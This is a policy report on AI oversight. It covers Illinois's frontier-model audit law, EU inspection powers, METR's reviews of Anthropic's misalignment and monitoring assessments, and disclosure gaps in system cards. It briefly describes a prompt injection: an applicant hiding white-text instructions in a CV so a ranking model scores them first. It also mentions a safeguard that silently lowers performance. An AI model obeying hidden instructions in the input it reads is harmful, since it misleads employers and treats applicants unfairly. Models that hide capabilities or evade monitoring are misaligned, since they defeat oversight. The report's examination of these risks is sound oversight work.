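Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, identifies independent verification as the significant addition, since the earlier laws rely on what developers write about themselves.

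The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028. From then on, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The computing and revenue thresholds match California's. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty applies to them, so they have time to fix any problems it finds.

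The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the signed law, describes the auditor's job most fully. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. But the developer still picks the auditor and pays for the work, and the bill creates no register of approved firms.

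Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make them read the files on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid them to take copies. These are sensible precautions against leaks, although an auditor who can't take proper notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding months later.

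The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the authority to ensure it
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
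- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Under the engrossed bill, these officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect, for example, trade secrets or security. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards.

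A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for every repeat. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. An unfavourable audit does not automatically lead to a fine, and the developer has no explicit duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But the Attorney General could draw much of the evidence for a case from the audit report, at least part of which the developer would have had to publish.

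The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.03% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Under the AI Act, the larger company could be fined up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million. In Illinois, a large developer may well worry more about the embarrassment of a published finding than about the penalty.

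### A clean audit and a safe model

The Illinois audit tests whether a developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls work, but it doesn't directly show that the model is safe. Suppose the developer in the earlier example did run all 300 attempts, but a faulty tool made every one fail. The auditor could correctly confirm that the developer had run the test it promised, had the right people review the result and published a summary, even though the faulty tool had made the test worthless.

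A good auditor might notice the faulty tool, especially with a technical expert on the team. But the bill does not require the auditor to rerun any tests, and it gives the auditor access to "materials" without mentioning the model. Each company also writes its own framework, so the standard depends heavily on the developer. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" is much harder to fault than one that deviates from its framework by promising 300 attempts and making 290.

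An audit could cover the published results in one way. The engrossed bill requires the auditor to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency reports, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who learned that a company had reported 300 failures but left out a success it had seen could hardly find the company compliant. But like California's ban, this one exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake would probably pass. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary claims about quality, so the audit would not help the homework tutor's maker check how well a model marks proofs.

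The audit may be narrower than summaries of the law suggest. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the engrossed bill limits it to the section on frameworks and disclosure. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor assessing internal controls would probably still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

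### How California and New York lost their audits

Illinois adopted an audit requirement after two larger states had tried to do so and given up. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

The audit requirement was vetoed with the rest of the bill, but the main objections were to the bill's scope. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, reports that he considered the bill too broadly written and not appropriately based on risk. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also feared that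 the bill's computing threshold would come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

After that, state legislators shifted their emphasis from liability toward transparency. California's second attempt, SB 53, at first kept an audit requirement but delayed it until 2030, and legislators removed it before passing the bill. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but the law Governor Hochul signed does not. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for the requirement but neither law includes it.

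By the time Illinois acted, the politics had changed somewhat. MultiState reports that OpenAI had endorsed the emerging state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also lists the Illinois bill with the California and New York laws as examples of states harmonising their rules. OpenAI therefore supported the general approach, but it might not have chosen to include the audit.

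Under the engrossed bill, Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if the federal version also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal scheme based purely on disclosure would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state law.

### Inspection by the EU AI Office

The AI Act lets the AI Office investigate general-purpose models in two stages when it sees a need, but the EU has no yearly audit for them.

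Under Article 91, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand the documentation a developer has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The requests sent to developers in August 2026 were an early use of the AI Office's new enforcement powers.

Article 92 allows the office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk evaluation. The office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including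 the source code.

These powers go further than the Illinois audit. The government chooses the examiner, so a firm hoping for repeat business from the developer has no part in the decision. The examiner can also test the model, so it could discover that all 300 failures came from a faulty tool. If the Commission finds a serious problem, Article 93 allows it to require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

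The drawback is that inspection is not required. An Illinois developer knows that an auditor will come every year, while a European inspection depends on the AI Office having the staff, the time and some ground for suspicion. Article 92 also does not require the office to publish its findings, so a deployer might never learn that an evaluation took place.

The US federal government has testers but little power to require testing. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and moved its focus from safety to security. According to OpenAI's blueprint, frontier developers have partnered with CAISI to evaluate models before release. In practice, this is closer to an evaluation by invitation than to a mandated audit.

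### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic, which had no legal duty to give it access, is the best recent evidence of what an outside examiner can add. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found weak reasoning in several places. Anthropic then gave METR a revised version in March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

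Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August in redacted form, was more ambitious. One part assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases this assessment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models, and one section contains Claude's review of the assessment.

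In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

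The finding on monitoring matters most for the comparison with disclosure. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report could not have reached that conclusion. This could happen even if everything Anthropic published was true, because a selection of true evidence can leave readers too confident.

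Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they did not test the monitoring or examine its records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. A stricter examination might have found more or cleared up some of the doubts.

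METR's access improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Two reports followed on November 5, both on the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Frontier AI frameworks depend on this kind of judgement, because a threshold is of little use if a developer can pass it without noticing.

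The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of closer access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says could often be plausibly interpreted in several ways.

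Some critics doubt that the arrangement deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who was living with or dating someone under audit would normally have to withdraw.

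Gyges wrote in September, before METR's autumn reviews. Those reviews count against the harshest version of the criticism, because an evaluator that publicly doubts a company's monitoring provides some kind of check. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic chose to admit METR, and a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

### Audits of hiring tools and online platforms

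Mandated audits of frontier developers have no track record yet, but New York City and the EU have tried similar duties in other areas. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit in the previous year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

These audits center on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to obtain an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and go on using the tool.

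Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The duty covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

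Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Illinois avoids the worst of the scope problem because its computing and revenue thresholds leave much less to a company's discretion. Only a handful of developers are large enough to qualify, so the state's Attorney General should at least know whose reports to expect.

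The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for Illinois. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, with confidential parts removed. The Illinois bill doesn't require such a response, and its audits would be more useful if it did.

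The first platform audits came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms carried out most of them, so a market for this work can appear quickly when a law creates the demand. An audit can give a regulator useful evidence, but the regulator still has to be willing to act on it, and it can also act without an audit. The heaviest early sanction, the Commission's €120 million fine on the social network X in December 2025, followed an investigation opened before the first audits were due. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, advertising database and limits on researchers' access to data.

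### The case for a mandate

Supporters of mandatory audits point out that outsiders can't check a self-report. The METR review is good evidence for this, since the public report left out the material that changed the evaluators' view of Anthropic's monitoring. The California dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers also suggests this.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a published statement has legal force even when nobody audits it. In California, a developer that lies about catastrophic risk can face a penalty, and an employee who knows the truth has legal protection. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a fair argument against a law that dictates how to test a model, but a weaker one against the Illinois audit, which mostly holds developers to rules they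 wrote themselves.

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues make a related case for starting with disclosure. Governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that act late may leave society exposed. Disclosure produces evidence that could ease this dilemma. Singer and colleagues trace this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The approach can't work unless someone can verify what companies say, so a mandated audit could be a later stage of the same policy, once there is more agreement on what auditors should look for.

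A mandatory yearly audit would also cover companies that never volunteer for evaluation. Evaluations done by invitation probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is, because the developers that invite them are likely to be those with the least to fear.

### The case against, and some answers

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Illinois requires competence in both auditing and frontier model safety, and few organisations have both. Many of the people who understand the models work or have worked for the developers, or have friends who do. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic if it had to meet an accountant's standard of independence. Supporters can answer that Illinois has given the market until 2028 to develop, and that accounting firms can contract specialists, much as the platform audits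 drew in established firms. That may produce enough auditors, but it doesn't guarantee their quality.

Opponents also point out that there is no settled standard to audit against. The "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois law come from financial accounting, where accountants have had decades to agree on what sound accounts look like. Those standards can guide an auditor on evidence and independence, but not on how many attempts a break-in test needs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on scope, and warns that such details have often blocked legislation. One reply is that an auditor can discover that a company ran 20 tests after promising 300 without a universal standard. Checking developers against their own promises works when the promises are specific, though it may also encourage developers to make vaguer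 ones.

Cost is a weaker objection at this scale. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.4% of its revenue, and the market leaders a far smaller share. Senior engineers' time and the risk of leaks may matter more to a developer than the fee. The restrictions on copying and note-taking are meant to limit that risk, though they also make the auditor's work harder. A bigger worry is that several states will pass slightly different audit laws. The engrossed Illinois bill recognises equivalent federal rules but not another state's audit.

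The objection that audits can give false assurance is harder to answer. A school might see that a developer had passed an independent audit and conclude that a tutor built on its model was safe for children, even though the audit never examined that. Developers would also have an incentive to advertise the result. The published report must describe the auditor's methods, so a careful reader could see what it covers, but most people will read only the headline. A 200-page system card can also look more reassuring than its contents justify, but an auditor's signature carries more authority than a company's own report, so misunderstanding it could do more damage.

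Several proposals try to fix these weaknesses by giving the government a larger role. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring developers to obtain a licence for each frontier model, after an audit by an approved independent agency. A neutral technical body such as NIST would set the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. This would provide the missing standard and ensure that auditors are approved, but it would turn an audit of past compliance into a condition of release, a much heavier form of regulation.

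Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, prefers to phase in private audits. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the government would examine developers itself at first and hand work to approved private firms only if a healthy market develops. It would keep the power to step in when those firms fail. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) adds that in the final phase, developers would choose some of their accredited verifiers, and the government would assign one for each area of risk. A verifier that the developer did not pick would have less reason to please it. But the government would have to find capable examiners of its own before the private market has produced enough of them, and it would recruit from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and the developers.

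## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers publish. The broadest measure of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced three times since 2023. In the latest edition, the average company disclosed about 41 of the 100 items the researchers looked for.

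### Thirteen companies, a hundred indicators

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on their flagship models. Seven did. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents, using an AI agent to help search, because it considered companies such as Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One unnamed company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

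Each indicator is worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model (34 indicators), the model itself and its release (30), and what happens once people use it (36). Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

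The final average was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the higher figures produce the published average.)

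The averages hide large differences between topics.

| Topic | Average score | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight scored nothing on size, languages, subjects or outside access |
| Usage | 25% | None gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | Four scored nothing on who uses the model and in which products |
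| Release | 69% | All published terms of use and a log of changes |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | All listed permitted and prohibited uses |

The company selling the homework tutor could therefore find out from any of the 13 developers which uses of the model were prohibited, but rarely what data the model was trained on. Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Six, including Amazon and Meta, had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer might struggle to tell which version it was using.

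### Many test results, little method

Companies publish plenty of test results, but much less of what a reader needs to judge them.

| Disclosure about tests | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning risk tests | 1 |
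| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |

The zero is the most serious figure for anyone comparing models by benchmark score, because they cannot rule out leaked answers for any of the 13.

The gap between 12 and 4 has a commercial explanation. Capability results are good marketing, which is also consistent with the White House scores, whereas publishing a risk could help a customer who later sues, according to Wan and colleagues. The four companies that reported risk tests on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. A company that tested for risks but published the results weeks after launch would not have earned the point.

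### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

Much of the sharp fall from the 2024 average of 58 to the 2025 result comes from changes in the index itself.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. A few changes made points easier to earn. For example, a developer that rents its computers can now get credit for saying that only its supplier knows how much energy those computers used.

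The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports, which let them disclose things they had never published. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Some of that difference probably reflects the second group's secrecy, but outsiders also can't find information that a company keeps in its internal files.

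About two-thirds of the fall in the overall average came from scoring a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, down only five or six points, but the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. Stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest of the fall. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

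The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell more clearly, from 74% of those Stanford CRFM approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The best evidence that some developers have become more secretive comes from comparing a company's answers on the same subject in both years.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
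| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Amazon | New versions | Would notify customers and give them time to move | No published protocol, though each model has a "lifecycle stage" |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Model weights | Open | Closed |

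The tutoring company would miss Amazon's promise most. Mistral's change differs because its flagship in 2024 was a small open model, while its 2025 flagship was a commercial model that it chose not to release for download. OpenAI also became vaguer about how it enforces its usage rules. Its GPT-4 card described human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans, but Wan and colleagues found much less on the subject in the o3 card.

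No 2026 edition of the transparency index had appeared by early December 2026. The index therefore covers models such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their developers have long since replaced, and it predates both California's law and the AI Office's enforcement powers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. The transparency index shows the same pattern, so the report should not count as independent confirmation.

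An index of this kind can't show whether disclosures are true. The researchers check that a company has answered a question in enough detail, so a developer that invented its energy figures would earn the same point as one that measured them. A high score also doesn't show that anyone used the information. Every indicator carries equal weight, so a chart of the company's teams counts as much as a risk assessment. A company can raise its score by putting more effort into the form, as IBM did by following the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores.

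### Downloadable models and their cards

Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than those that keep their weights private, but the average is misleading. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged 30. A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

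A newer comparison found somewhat better disclosure, though it used different questions and models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. A smaller, related model from the same developer scored only 32, so a provider's reputation doesn't reliably indicate how well a particular model is documented.

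*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. The researchers searched the models' cards for safety-related keywords, licences and acceptable use policies.

| In the documentation | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
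| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every popular model now has a model card, but the cards vary greatly in depth. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained, which suggests that users don't reward good documentation. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Meta and Google used more of these keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team.

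Chae and colleagues' figure for use policies doesn't count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, because Qwen's model cards and licences don't mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and counting them would bring the share with a use policy to about 40%. Leaving the policy out is defensible, since a software company that reads only the card wouldn't learn that it exists.

Counting keywords is also a crude way to measure depth. A card that mentions weapons only to say that nobody tested for them would count as covering the subject, while a short card that links to a detailed technical report might seem to disclose little. Disclosure looks worse on a closer reading. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content without saying how anyone tested it, what went wrong or under which conditions. Their paper argues for a new standard "safety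 card", which gave them a reason to look for faults, but any reader can easily check this one.

### What the public learns after release

A system card describes a model at launch. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers the period afterwards. Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to assess 13 providers' progress since 2025 in sharing information about how people use their models, the models' effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and user feedback.

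The leading providers made "significant" progress on usage and "moderate" progress on incidents, societal effects and feedback. The rest made "limited" progress on incidents and "moderate" progress on societal effects and feedback. The summary rates their progress on usage as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. These grades measure progress, so a provider that began with almost nothing could earn a respectable grade while still disclosing little.

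The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for and which jobs it may affect. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. But providers disclose much less about harm. They report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse is unknown. A school deciding whether to buy a homework tutor built on a model could learn that students use the model heavily, but not how often it gives them dangerous advice.

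Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly have developers share information privately rather than publish it. The EU's documentation form and California's confidential risk summaries are both examples. Regulators may therefore learn more each year without much being added to the public record.

### Late and missing system cards

Even system cards, the most established form of disclosure, have not reliably appeared on launch day. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google published a report later that spring, after customers had already been using the model.

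OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a few weeks later and decided not to publish a card for it, because it was "not a frontier model", a spokesperson explained, according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. That may be a fair reason to skip testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, but it is a poor reason to leave out everything else. GPT-4.1 beat some existing models at programming, so software companies had good reason to build on it, and they needed to know its limits whether or not OpenAI considered it a frontier model.

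In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. It still hadn't published one about a week later, when *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI.

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including some biological research and cyberattacks. A later update to the post added that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

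The post's title claims more than its evidence supports. The post says that, as far as its authors know, OpenAI had run no safety evaluations on Pro, but a missing card doesn't show whether OpenAI tested the model privately. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. OpenAI could argue that one card covers both versions if Pro is essentially the same model with more computing time per answer, but results for the weaker version may understate what Pro can do. Extra computing time can change a test result greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. California's law, which already applied by then, requires a report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but it is unclear whether a Pro version qualifies.

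A developer can publish a system card on time and still disclose less than it did in the last one. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A deployer affected by it might spend days looking for a fault in its own software. The analysis found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

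### Why developers write so little

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Most had adapted someone else's model, and only two worked on foundation models, so the findings are more representative of the many lesser-known published models than of those from OpenAI or Google. Many of the obstacles the interviewees described would also apply to a large company.

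Several developers doubted that anyone read their documentation. One had documented ethical considerations at length and never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another found that users skipped the documentation and asked questions on the chat service Discord instead.

Others had reasons to withhold information. One had trained a model partly on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble if they described the data. People in industry worried about helping competitors, and one needed a vice-president's approval to publish a dataset. Marketing concerns also discouraged disclosure. A developer who had left out detailed limitations asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses, and another, at a start-up selling efficient models, admitted that efficiency figures took priority over tests for false or biased answers.

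Some developers didn't know how to measure what they were supposed to report. One built a model for writing stories and couldn't find a good benchmark for storytelling. Another tested for bias with a common set of face images because the test was easy to run and others used it, but didn't test for hallucinations because few companies reported them. The team that wrote the most thorough risk section in the study had help from its employer's ethics group.

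Responsibility was also unclear. Some developers thought that bias came from public datasets and that somebody else had probably checked them. One told users to test the model again for their own purposes. This is sensible advice for a tutoring company, but if everyone along the chain leaves the checking to someone else, nobody documents the original fault.

The largest developers have more money and staff, so lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for them. Wan and colleagues attribute much of these companies' nondisclosure to incentives. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and companies keep details of their computing secret from competitors because they spend heavily on it. Businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, so they ask harder questions than consumers do, which may explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses scored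 so well. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

The companies' explanations for withholding information vary in quality. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details of training data could help someone poison the data, and that computing figures, combined with a model's size and design, could help rivals or attackers reverse-engineer the model. These risks are a plausible reason to withhold exact figures, but they don't explain why Google earned no points for basic information about the model.

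IBM disclosed all 34 items about the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none. IBM risked less by disclosing, since it said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total and it was not competing to build the most powerful system. Still, a range that wide means companies have considerable freedom to choose how much they disclose.

Developers also disclose more when researchers ask them directly. Wang and colleagues found no public information on how 11 of the 16 White House signatories protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, which covers a different but overlapping group, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and some did so for the first time because the researchers asked.

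## What does a deployer need to know, and which document says it?

A hypothetical mid-sized European software firm wants to sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. It has no AI lab, so it pays a developer for access to a foundation model through an online interface. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and the model returns a score and a short reason for each applicant. Real firms face the same decisions, and the disclosures described so far provide only part of the information they need.

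In EU law the firm is a downstream provider, and the employers who buy the tool are the deployers. The firm is also the provider of a high-risk AI system, since the European Commission's *Employment* page lists job matching and ranking tools as an example. This is true even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system counts if it significantly influences selection, even if it doesn't determine the outcome.

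The duties on such systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), but an employer that signs a three-year contract today will still be using the tool then.

### Five decisions

The firm first has to decide whether to use the model. If the developer forbids customers to rank job applicants with it, the firm must choose another model. Otherwise, the firm needs the model's error rates on similar tasks in the languages its applicants write in, and the results of any bias tests. It also needs to know how long the developer keeps the CVs and whether the developer trains on them.

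The firm then has to choose a version, since developers often sell a large model, a cheaper one and last year's model at the same time. The cheaper one may handle English CVs well but Polish ones badly. The firm needs to know each version's exact name, how it differs from the previous one and how long the developer will keep it available.

The firm needs a list of known failures to choose safeguards. For example, an applicant could use white text to hide an instruction in their CV for the model to rank them first. If the developer has measured how often such tricks work, the firm can judge whether stripping out hidden text is enough or whether a person should check every unusually high score.

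The firm then has to decide what to tell clients and regulators. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), the technical documentation for a high-risk system must state the system's expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people it will assess. The firm must also keep any automatic system logs it controls, but it usually can't see logs made on the developer's servers.

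Finally, the firm has to know when to retest. It knows about its own changes, such as new instructions to the model or a first client in Portugal, but it can't ask about a developer's update it hasn't heard of. Schnurr therefore recommends contracts under which the supplier answers questions and also reports changes without being asked. If an update makes the rankings worse, switching to another model may be expensive. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that this can happen when a product is built around one model's quirks.

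### Matching needs to documents

In the table, "if agreed" means that the firm gets the information only if its contract provides for it.

| Information the firm needs | EU form | California report | Typical system card | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether to use the model** | | | | |
| Permission to use it for recruitment | Yes | Yes, if there are restrictions | Sometimes | Yes |
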